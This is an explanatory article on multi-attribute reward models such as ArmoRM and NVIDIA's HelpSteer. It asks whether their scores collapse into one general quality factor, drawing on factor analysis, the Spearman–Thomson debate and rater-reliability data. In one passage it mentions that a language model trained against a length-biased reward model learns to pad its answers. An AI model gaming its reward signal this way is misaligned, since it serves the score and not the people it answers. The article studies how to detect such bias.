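# Whether multi-attribute reward scores reduce to one general quality factor

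## What is a multi-attribute reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how highly people (or an AI standing in for them) would rate the answer. Developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT and Claude, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

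A multi-attribute reward model returns several scores, whereas most reward models return one. Each score corresponds to a named property, or attribute, on which raters graded the training answers, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety. NVIDIA used its HelpSteer datasets to train models that return five scores. ArmoRM, released in 2024, returns nineteen. How these models were trained partly determines whether their scores measure different things or mostly reflect one general judgement of quality.

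### Training on pairs and training on ratings

The usual single-score model learns from comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set out the standard recipe, which rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

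$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

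The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a Bradley-Terry model can therefore shift all its scores for a given prompt by any amount without changing the loss, so a 4 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than a 2 on another.

The alternative is to learn from absolute grades. A rater gives each answer a number on a fixed scale for every attribute, and the network learns to predict those numbers. For $k$ attributes, with $a_j$ the rater's grade and $s_j$ the model's score, the squared-error loss on one answer is

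$$L_{\text{rating}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j - a_j)^2$$

ArmoRM's model card, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has a real case. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the answer is a bare list of words. On a scale from 0 to 4, the human grades for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. ArmoRM predicted 2.78, 2.86, 3.48, 1.38 and 1.30. The squared errors are 0.05, 0.02, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.49, which add up to 1.21. (ArmoRM works internally on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same errors sum to about 0.05.)

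Grades carry more information than choices do. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that converting grades into a simple preference turns a pair of responses graded 1 and 5 into the same training example as a pair graded 2 and 3.

### Five scores from one network

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall grade. Correctness means that the answer includes all the relevant facts and makes no errors, and coherence means that it is expressed clearly and consistently. Complexity is intellectual depth, meaning whether writing the answer took an expert or only basic command of the language. Verbosity is the amount of detail. About 200 annotators in the United States graded 37,120 answers, each without comparison to other answers. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used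 about 1,000 annotators. At least three of them graded each answer, and they graded the two answers to a prompt one after the other. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

The HelpSteer2 reward model is a language model with a small addition. The network reads the prompt and the answer and computes, at the last token of its final layer, a vector that serves as its summary of the whole text. This vector is the hidden state, $h$. A linear layer turns it into five numbers:

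$$s_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

The head for each attribute consists of a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$. All five heads take the same $h$ as input, so an answer's correctness and helpfulness scores can differ only because the two heads have different weight vectors or constants.

NVIDIA built one such model on Llama 3 70B and another on its own Nemotron-4 340B, and trained the heads and the network together for two passes over the data. Errors on all five attributes therefore shaped the hidden state. But nothing in the loss favours heads that give different scores. The model lowers its error by matching the human grades, and in HelpSteer2 the grades for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94. A model that predicted both almost perfectly would return scores that correlate about as strongly.

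### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

ArmoRM produces more scores, and fitting them took less compute. It builds on a Bradley-Terry reward model that was already trained, a version of Llama 3 8B from the project that *RLHF Workflow* (2024) documents. This model's weights stayed frozen. It processed every training answer once, and an ordinary regression solver on a CPU then fitted nineteen linear heads to the saved hidden states. A separate second stage trained the gating weights, which combine the nineteen scores into one reward.

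Freezing the network might make the nineteen scores less distinct by tilting them all towards general preference. Earlier training had adapted its hidden states to the single task of telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and the heads can use only what a linear readout recovers from those states. But the network began as a language model, so its hidden states may still hold plenty of other information about a text.

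The builders call each attribute an objective. The nineteen come from seven datasets.

| Dataset | Objectives | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | human annotators |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails-30k | is safe | human crowdworkers |
| CodeUltraFeedback | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
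| Prometheus | Prometheus score | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Capybara | overall quality | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | JudgeLM score | GPT-4 Turbo |

An eighth dataset, Argilla-Math-Preference, adds examples to UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective but no new objective. By this count, the grades came from humans for six objectives and from OpenAI's models for the other thirteen.

The grades in the table were not all produced in the same way. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 four answers to a prompt at once and asked it to grade each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. They count an answer as truthful if it agrees with the instructions and with real-world knowledge and does not contradict itself, and as honest if it expresses uncertainty where the model does not know. The overall score came from a separate request, in which GPT-4 wrote a critique of one answer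 at a time.

For the safety objective, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers check questions and answers against 14 categories of harm. An answer counts as safe only if the exchange poses no risk in any category. In the 30,000-example version that ArmoRM uses, a single crowdworker judged each exchange. The questions are deliberately provocative, and one small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the answers.

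In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) assigned 2,000 programming instructions to each of five code objectives. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded each answer only on the objective assigned to its instruction, so no answer has both a readability grade and a style grade.

The Prometheus score is unlike the others. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a scoring rubric and a target score from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 wrote an answer to deserve that score. They used about a thousand rubrics, including one for whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. ArmoRM pools all of these under one objective, so it is hard to say what property the head should measure, other than success by some standard.

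The two remaining objectives are scores for overall quality. Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools, had GPT-4 grade the Capybara conversations with UltraFeedback's method. For the OpenOrca pairs, Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes a procedure in which GPT-4 Turbo grades two answers side by side.

Each training example has grades only from its own dataset. A HelpSteer answer has grades for five of the nineteen attributes and a BeaverTails answer has a grade for one, and the loss skips the rest. Because the hidden states are fixed and the squared errors are added together, training amounts to fitting nineteen separate regressions, and one head's grades don't affect another head. After training, however, every head scores every text, so the safety head scores an algebra proof even though its training data contained none.

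No answer has both a HelpSteer correctness grade and an UltraFeedback truthfulness grade, so researchers can compare those two objectives only through the trained model's scores.

Some of the model's objectives overlap by design. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues noted that HelpSteer's correctness is much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. They kept such objectives separate because different judges had followed different rubrics. They were therefore not claiming, by using nineteen heads, that answers have nineteen separate qualities, and a close match between the two helpfulness scores would be a sign that the model works.

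### One number for ranking, and how RewardBench tests it

A multi-attribute model still has to produce a single number to rank answers. ArmoRM subtracts a length penalty from its scores, then combines them using its gating weights. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used the fixed sum 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence in some of their training runs.

RewardBench, the most common yardstick in this literature, tests only that final number. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer that people have checked. The model wins if it scores the better answer higher, by however small a margin, and its result is the percentage of wins; guessing gives 50. The prompts fall into four categories:

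- Chat has ordinary requests, with answers of clearly different quality.
- Chat Hard has trick questions, and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety rewards refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, and also rewards helpful replies to harmless questions that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning sets correct code or mathematics against versions with errors.

The overall score may also include a fifth category of test sets from older preference datasets, at half weight. ArmoRM scored 89.0, the highest of the open models that Lambert and colleagues ranked. Its combined reward therefore usually picks the right answer, but a model whose nineteen scores were copies of one another could do equally well.

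### Why builders wanted several scores

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM mainly to make rewards interpretable, since a single score doesn't show why a response received it. In their hypothetical example, helpfulness accounts for 40 per cent of a reward and length for 60 per cent. Anyone who saw that breakdown would know that the model has a length bias. Wang and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to steer the model, for example by shifting all the weight to helpfulness once they had found the bias.

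Concern about length also motivated HelpSteer. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model that learns only from people's choices between answers can learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained against it will then pad its answers. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues argued that a model which must predict verbosity explicitly can distinguish it from quality. That is a reasonable hope, but adding a verbosity head does not by itself remove the effect of length on the helpfulness head. The ArmoRM paper reports that most of its objectives were highly correlated with verbosity.

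Weighting and reporting the scores separately is useful only to the extent that the scores are distinct. Suppose every score were an increasing linear function of one underlying number $g$, so that $s_j = c_j g + d_j$ with every $c_j$ positive. Any weighted sum with positive weights would then also increase with $g$, so all such weights would rank the answers in the same order. Moving weight from helpfulness to correctness would not change the ranking, and a report that a reward was "60 per cent correctness" would describe the arithmetic but give no information about the answer. Real scores are not that extreme, but how close they come has to be measured.

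### Reward modelling in 2026

Fixed heads are now one approach among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats the Bradley-Terry model as the canonical reward model. But developers increasingly use automatic checks for tasks with checkable answers, and generative reward models, which are language models that write out their judgements, for other tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes both. Its generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. A penalty limits length, and answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get a reward of zero.

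Recent work still uses named attributes, in the form of rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a single prompt; one model writes the criteria and another applies them. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) was trained on the median grades of several frontier models and grades an answer criterion by criterion. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the older scheme of fixed attributes, with separate rating prompts for instruction following and honesty.

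Rubrics can be unreliable. *C2* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming the rubric is correct, and trains its judge to reject rubrics it finds untrustworthy. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found in tests that automatically generated rubrics can give higher scores to answers that break the test's rules of evidence than to honest answers.

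## What would it mean for the scores to reduce to one factor?

People who suspect that a reward model's scores are really one score could have any of three claims in mind:

- The scores rise and fall together. An answer with a high correctness score usually has high helpfulness and coherence scores as well. This is a claim about the scores of a particular collection of answers.
- The head directions coincide. The weight vectors $w_j$ point almost the same way, so every head picks up the same feature of the hidden state. This is a claim about the model's weights, and anyone who has them can check it without scoring a single answer.
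- One score is enough. A single number predicts which of two answers people will prefer as well as all the scores together do. This is a claim about people's choices as much as about the model.

If the heads' directions coincided exactly, all the scores would depend on one number, and the other two claims would follow. The reverse does not hold, because scores can rise and fall together even when the heads point in quite different directions. Two scores that almost always agree may also differ in the respect that decides people's choices.

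### Correlations and principal components

The correlation between two scores measures how closely they follow a straight line over a set of answers. It is computed by subtracting each score's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, multiplying the two results for each answer and averaging the products. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if the scores have no linear relation and −1 if the points lie exactly on a falling line. A correlation matrix is a square grid of the correlations between all the scores, with ones on the diagonal. Five scores make 10 pairs, and ArmoRM's nineteen make 171.

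Principal component analysis condenses the grid by first finding the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from answer to answer, with the squared weights constrained to add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as scores. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of $k$ scores add up to $k$, and dividing a component's eigenvalue by $k$ gives its share of the total variance.

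Suppose every pair of scores has the same positive correlation $r$. The first component then gives each score the same weight, $1/\sqrt{k}$. The plain sum of the scores has a variance made up of $k$ ones and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r$, and the weights divide this by $k$:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k} = 1 + (k-1)r$$

If every pair of $k$ scores has the same positive correlation $r$, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is $1+(k-1)r$ and each of the others is $1-r$. Five scores with pairwise correlations of 0.6 therefore have a first eigenvalue of 3.4, which is 68 per cent of the variance, and four others of 0.4, or 8 per cent each. By comparison, five uncorrelated scores would have 20 per cent of the variance on each component.

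### A general factor with group factors beneath it

Principal components only redescribe the scores. Factor analysis goes further and models how the scores could have arisen. In its simplest version,

$$s_j = \ell_j\, g + u_j$$

where $s_j$ is now the standardised score, $g$ is a general factor with a variance of 1, $\ell_j$ is the loading of attribute $j$ on it, and $u_j$ is whatever belongs to that score alone. Since the $u_j$ are uncorrelated with one another, two scores can correlate only through $g$, and their correlation is $\ell_i \ell_j$. Five scores correlated at 0.6 have loadings of $\sqrt{0.6}$, about 0.77, so the general factor accounts for 60 per cent of each score's variance. The first principal component reached 68 per cent because it also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each score.

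If some scores also have something in common that the rest lack, an analyst can add group factors beneath the general one. Intelligence researchers ended up with this arrangement. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes John Carroll's 1993 synthesis of hundreds of datasets, which puts a general factor above a layer of broad abilities.

A large first component can easily hide such groups. Suppose helpfulness, correctness and coherence correlate with one another at 0.7, complexity and verbosity also correlate at 0.7, and every pair across the two groups correlates at 0.4. A general factor then accounts for 40 per cent of each score's variance and a group factor for 30 per cent. The eigenvalues are 3.09, 1.01 and three of 0.30, so the first component explains 62 per cent of the total variance. It would also explain 62 per cent if there were no groups and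 all ten pairs correlated at their average, 0.52. The groups show up in the second component, where the loadings of complexity and verbosity have the opposite sign to those of the other three scores.

Analysts have several rules for deciding whether to keep a component like that, and the rules can give different answers. One is to keep any component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it carries more variance than a single score. The second component just passes, with 1.01, but it would fail, with 0.89, if the correlation across groups were 0.45 instead of 0.4. Another is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order, in a scree plot, and look for the point where they level off. Here the last three are equal and much smaller, which supports keeping two components. A third rule, parallel analysis, is to compare the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. With tens of thousands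 of answers, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so the result is nearly the same as under the first rule.

A significance test can also show whether one factor leaves more correlation unexplained than chance would, but in a very large sample a trivial discrepancy is enough to fail it. In his lecture notes *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi recommends checking which number of factors best predicts new data. He writes that scree plots rarely have a sharp break, "leading to a lot of squinting and judgment calls", and that he has never understood why someone would require the factors to explain 50 per cent of the variance and not 40 or 60.

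### Perpendicular heads can give correlated scores

In a reward model with linear heads, the correlations follow from two things: the weight vectors and the hidden states of the answers. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each of their coordinates varies and which coordinates vary together. The covariance of two unstandardised scores is then

$$\operatorname{cov}(s_i, s_j) = w_i^{\top} S\, w_j$$

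and their correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{w_i^{\top} S\, w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^{\top} S\, w_i)(w_j^{\top} S\, w_j)}}$$

The usual measure of whether two directions coincide is the cosine of the angle between them, $w_i^{\top} w_j / (\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert w_j \rVert)$, which is the same formula without $S$. The two values are guaranteed to agree only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

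Two heads can have perpendicular weight vectors and still produce highly correlated scores. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates, $h_1$ with a variance of 19 and $h_2$ with a variance of 1, and the heads have weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their scores, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, each have a variance of 20, and their covariance is $19 - 1 = 18$, so they correlate at 18/20, or 0.9. The correlation is high because the scores differ only in the sign of $h_2$, which varies much less than $h_1$.

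Two heads can also have uncorrelated scores when their weights point in fairly similar directions. For example, the weights $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but if $h_1$ has a variance of 1 and $h_2$ a variance of 9, the covariance of the scores is $9 - 9 = 0$.

Real hidden states are much longer. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, gives a length of 4,096 for Skywork-Reward, a single-score model built, like ArmoRM, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In that many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees) would therefore be far above chance, although the directions would still be far from identical. Angles can also exaggerate the difference between two heads. The heads may differ mainly in their weights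 along directions in which the hidden states barely vary. Those weights barely affect the scores, and a regression has little information for estimating them.

### A large first component does not prove a single cause

The idea of a general factor comes from the psychology of intelligence. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman correlated preparatory-school boys' abilities in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical tones apart. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between Classics and French to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. They also formed what he called a hierarchy, the pattern expected if each correlation is the product of the two abilities' loadings on one factor. In that case, dividing a third ability's correlation with Classics by its correlation with French should give the same ratio whichever third ability is used.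 The ratios are fairly constant, at 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for telling tones apart and 1.11 for music. Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate because they all draw on one common function, or group of functions.

Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern does not require a general factor. He simulated ten tests taken by 36 boys. Each boy's score on a test was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. If two tests use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and share $m$ of them, their scores should correlate at $m/\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$. For example, one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they shared 5, which gives 0.24. Of the 145 dice thrown for each boy, 109 counted in only one test, and none counted in more than five.

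Thomson's dice results had no general factor behind them, yet they passed Spearman's check. Spearman's measure of how closely the columns of correlations match, which should be 1 under a single factor, averaged 1.04. Thomson had chosen the arrangement of dice deliberately. He argued that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping causes, but he did not think he had disproved general ability.

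The overlap doesn't need careful design either. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi simulated eleven tests that drew at random on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were shared by all eleven. One factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and the one-factor model passed a standard statistical test. The average across a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent. He also generated random matrices of positive correlations for five variables, in which a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. If all the correlations are positive, every variable must load positively on the leading factor, and the size of that factor mostly reflects how large the correlations are.

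Defenders of Spearman reply that Thomson reintroduced the general factor in another form. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes this argument about Thomson's later theory, in which each test samples from a pool of small mental "bonds". Tredoux writes that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and that the proportion of bonds a test uses is its loading on the general factor under another name. This is a fair objection to the later theory, but it has less force against the 1916 dice, which Thomson assigned to particular tests. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, treat the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

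A reward model's scores could have a large first component even if the model computes no single quantity that corresponds to quality. Many separate flaws, each affecting a few scores, could produce this pattern. For example, a factual error may lower an answer's correctness and helpfulness scores, missing steps may lower helpfulness and complexity, and a muddled order may lower coherence and helpfulness.

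Researchers can inspect the heads that produce the scores, an advantage Spearman and Thomson lacked. Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggest that geometry might distinguish the two theories where correlations cannot, because scores produced by a few factors must, apart from noise, lie on a line, a plane or another flat space with few dimensions. A trained reward model always gives the same text the same scores, so they contain no rater's noise. Whatever remains in a score after removing the general factor is therefore something the head computed from the text, though it may not be useful.

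### What can raise or lower a correlation

The correlation between two attributes depends on the set of answers as well as the attributes, and can be very different for another set. Measurement error alone can also make two identical things look distinct. Spearman demonstrated this with a target made of numbered bands. A man and a woman each shot repeatedly at the same series of bands, but their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by $\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.36}$ gives a corrected correlation of 1.00. Similarly, ratings of two attributes may correlate weakly because the raters were careless, not because the attributes differ.

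Range restriction also lowers correlations. In the earlier example of five scores correlated at 0.6, the general factor contributes 0.6 of each score's variance and the rest contributes 0.4. If we keep only answers of similar overall quality, so that the general factor's standard deviation halves, its variance falls to a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.15. The correlation then falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.4), or 0.27, even though the attributes and the reward model are the same. A dataset of answers from models of very different ability can therefore show a strong general factor that nearly disappears among answers from one good model.

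Mixing good and bad answers has the opposite effect. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are competent and half are broken, and the competent half averages four points higher on every attribute. Within each half, the scores on each attribute have a standard deviation of one point, and the attributes are uncorrelated. Over the whole dataset, any two attributes correlate at 0.8. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* gives the general result that a mixture of two clusters can produce the same means and covariances as a model with one continuous factor.

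Scores also cluster by prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score 9 and 7 for correctness and 7 and 9 for coherence, while two answers to a hard prompt score 3 and 1 for correctness and 1 and 3 for coherence. Across all four answers, correctness and coherence correlate at 0.8. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, because the more correct answer is always the less coherent one. A person choosing between two answers to the same prompt therefore has to trade correctness against coherence, even though the two are positively correlated in the pooled data.

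Pooling can also hide a correlation. Class order in Spearman's school depended partly on age, which had almost nothing to do with telling tones apart. Removing the effect of age raised the correlation between school performance and tone discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69. Similarly, pooling prompts that call for long answers with other prompts could hide a correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, because the long-answer prompts raise verbosity for good and bad answers alike.

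Ranking depends only on differences between answers to one prompt. The difference between two answers' scores on attribute $j$ is $w_j \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ now stand for the two answers' hidden states, so anything that the prompt adds equally to both cancels out. The covariance of the hidden states splits accordingly:

$$S = S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}}$$

The first part comes from differences between the prompts' averages, and the second from differences among answers to the same prompt. A pooled correlation uses all of $S$, but the relevant correlation for ranking uses only $S_{\text{within}}$.

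### Predicting preferences is a separate matter

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to how well it predicts preferences. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity scores correlate at 0.95. The first component, their sum, accounts for 97.5 per cent of the variance, and the second, their difference, accounts for 2.5 per cent. If people prefer whichever answer is more helpful than its length would suggest, their choice depends on the difference, and the sum does not help predict it. Shalizi warns in his lecture notes that the smallest component may be the only informative one. Conversely, five scores could be completely uncorrelated and one would still be enough to predict preferences if people cared only about correctness.

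Psychologists have argued for decades over whether specific abilities predict anything that general intelligence does not. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reports that psychologists agreed around 2000 that specific abilities added little, but later shifted towards the view that they matter.

The comparison needs care in reward models, because any fixed weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head:

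$$\sum_j c_j s_j = \Big(\sum_j c_j w_j\Big) \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

With the same hidden state, no fixed weighting of nineteen scores can beat the best possible single head. Several scores can do better only if they are combined more flexibly, for example with weights that change from prompt to prompt, as in ArmoRM. Training on several attributes might still help by improving the hidden state or making better use of scarce data. But the right baseline for a set of scores is a single score trained on people's choices, not the helpfulness score alone.

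### What each claim predicts

| Claim | Expected if it is true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The scores rise and fall together | High correlations among answers to the same prompt, with one large eigenvalue and the others small | Correlations that shrink within prompts even among answers of varied quality, or a clear second component |
| The head directions coincide | Cosines close to 1, and scores that move together on every kind of text | Wide angles that also produce different scores on real answers |
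| One score is enough | No gain on new preference pairs over a single score trained on the same choices | A repeated gain from adding the other scores |

Changing an answer and scoring it again separates a single cause from overlapping ones more directly than any of these observations. A targeted pair consists of two answers to the same prompt that differ clearly on one attribute and little on the others, such as an answer and a copy with a wrong date put into it. If one general quantity drives all the scores, the error should lower every score in proportion to its loading. If the scores have overlapping causes, correctness should fall, helpfulness perhaps a little less, and verbosity hardly at all.

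## How correlated are the ratings that the models learn from?

Human graders treat some attributes as near duplicates and keep others apart. In NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets, the grades for helpfulness and correctness almost coincide, those for coherence follow them loosely, and those for complexity and verbosity have little to do with either. Wang and colleagues give these figures, for grades from 0 to 4:

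| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean (standard deviation), HelpSteer | Mean (standard deviation), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) |
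| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) |

These are pooled correlations, so they are not quite the ones that matter for ranking answers to a single prompt.

Wang and colleagues also ran a regression that predicts helpfulness from the other four HelpSteer attributes. It explained 73.0 per cent of the variance in helpfulness, which they took as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful. But correctness alone correlates with helpfulness at 0.8525 and so explains $0.8525^2$, or 72.7 per cent, of the variance. The other three attributes add about 0.3 percentage points. Each attribute's contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 answers even a trivial contribution will be. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, yet it adds almost nothing to the prediction once correctness is known.

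### Recovering some of the missing correlations

The published tables list correlations with helpfulness only, which leaves six of the ten pairs blank. The regression narrows down three of them for HelpSteer. Let $x$ be the correlation between correctness and coherence. Adding coherence to a regression that already contains correctness raises the explained share of variance by

$$\frac{(0.6348 - 0.8525\,x)^2}{1 - x^2}$$

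This cannot exceed the total that all three extra attributes add, which is at most 0.0037 after allowing for rounding in the 73.0 per cent. So $x$ must be between 0.69 and 0.79. By the same argument, the correlation of correctness with complexity is between 0.21 and 0.34, and with verbosity between 0.23 and 0.37.

These numbers suggest that a general factor in HelpSteer would be practically the same as correctness, as the annotators graded it. With a correlation of 0.74 between correctness and coherence, the one-factor model gives loadings of about 0.86 for helpfulness, 1.00 for correctness and 0.74 for coherence. The factor would account for only 8 per cent of the variance in complexity and 9 per cent in verbosity, and would imply a correlation of 0.08 between those two. HelpSteer is public, so the actual correlation is easy to check. If it is much higher, that would point to a second factor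 for how long and demanding an answer is.

Open Assistant, an older dataset, has attributes that are less alike. Volunteers graded its answers for quality, creativity and humour, and Wang and colleagues found that quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour. They had expected this, since a joke may improve a story but spoils a business letter. So people don't simply give a good answer high grades for everything, but they do give similar grades when the definitions overlap. For example, under HelpSteer's definitions of helpfulness and correctness, an answer that leaves out half of what the user needed gets low grades for both.

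### Why the correlations changed in HelpSteer2

A single NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the HelpSteer answers. People wrote 6 per cent of the HelpSteer2 answers, and three generations of NVIDIA models and Mistral's Mixtral wrote the rest. The HelpSteer2 answers were on average three times as long as those in HelpSteer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in coherence's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.63 to 0.50, to the stronger models. Nearly all the new answers are coherent, so coherence scores no longer distinguish helpful answers from unhelpful ones very well. The standard deviations support this explanation. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by that of coherence gives the slope, the average difference in helpfulness associated with one point of coherence. The slope was 0.81 in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2.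 Incoherence is therefore associated with at least as large a drop in helpfulness as before, but fewer answers are incoherent, and helpfulness varies more for other reasons.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 argues that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once every answer reads well. That may be part of the reason, but a change in procedure is another likely cause. HelpSteer had only one annotator's grade for each answer, while HelpSteer2 combines several. Combining grades removes some random error, which raises correlations even if annotators think about the two attributes as they did before.

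Complexity and verbosity, by contrast, became less correlated with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues infer that intellectual depth and detail swayed the annotators less when they judged helpfulness, and they welcome this as a safeguard against rewarding length. But verbosity could still matter a good deal to helpfulness. Its average grade rose from 1.53 to 2.00, the middle of the scale. If annotators dislike both curt and rambling answers, helpfulness will peak somewhere in the middle and the correlation will be near zero.

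### How much of the correlation is halo?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, correlated too highly and too evenly to be believable. Later writers, including William Cooper in 1981, separated true halo, which exists because good qualities often do occur together, from illusory halo, which is an error the rater adds. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) similarly defines halo in essay marking as correlation among a marker's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain.

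Agreement between raters gives one way to estimate whether an annotator's mistakes on helpfulness and correctness are related. It indicates how reliable the two grades are, and Spearman's correction for measurement error implies that this reliability limits how highly they can correlate if the mistakes are unrelated. A correlation above that limit means that the mistakes are related.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. It is 1 when two annotators always give the same grade and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and it penalises a gap of four points sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. In the final dataset it was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

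$$R = \frac{3\kappa}{1 + 2\kappa}$$

The averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.92 for both attributes. If errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages could correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.919 \times 0.920}$, or 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94, slightly above that limit.

| Attribute | Agreement between two raters | Reliability of the average of three | Ceiling on the correlation with helpfulness | Actual correlation | Actual divided by ceiling |
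|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The last column estimates the correlation that error-free grades would have. The value for helpfulness and correctness is 1.03, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the two grades must share some errors. The correction hardly changes the low correlations for complexity and verbosity, so they would still be low if every annotator were perfectly consistent.

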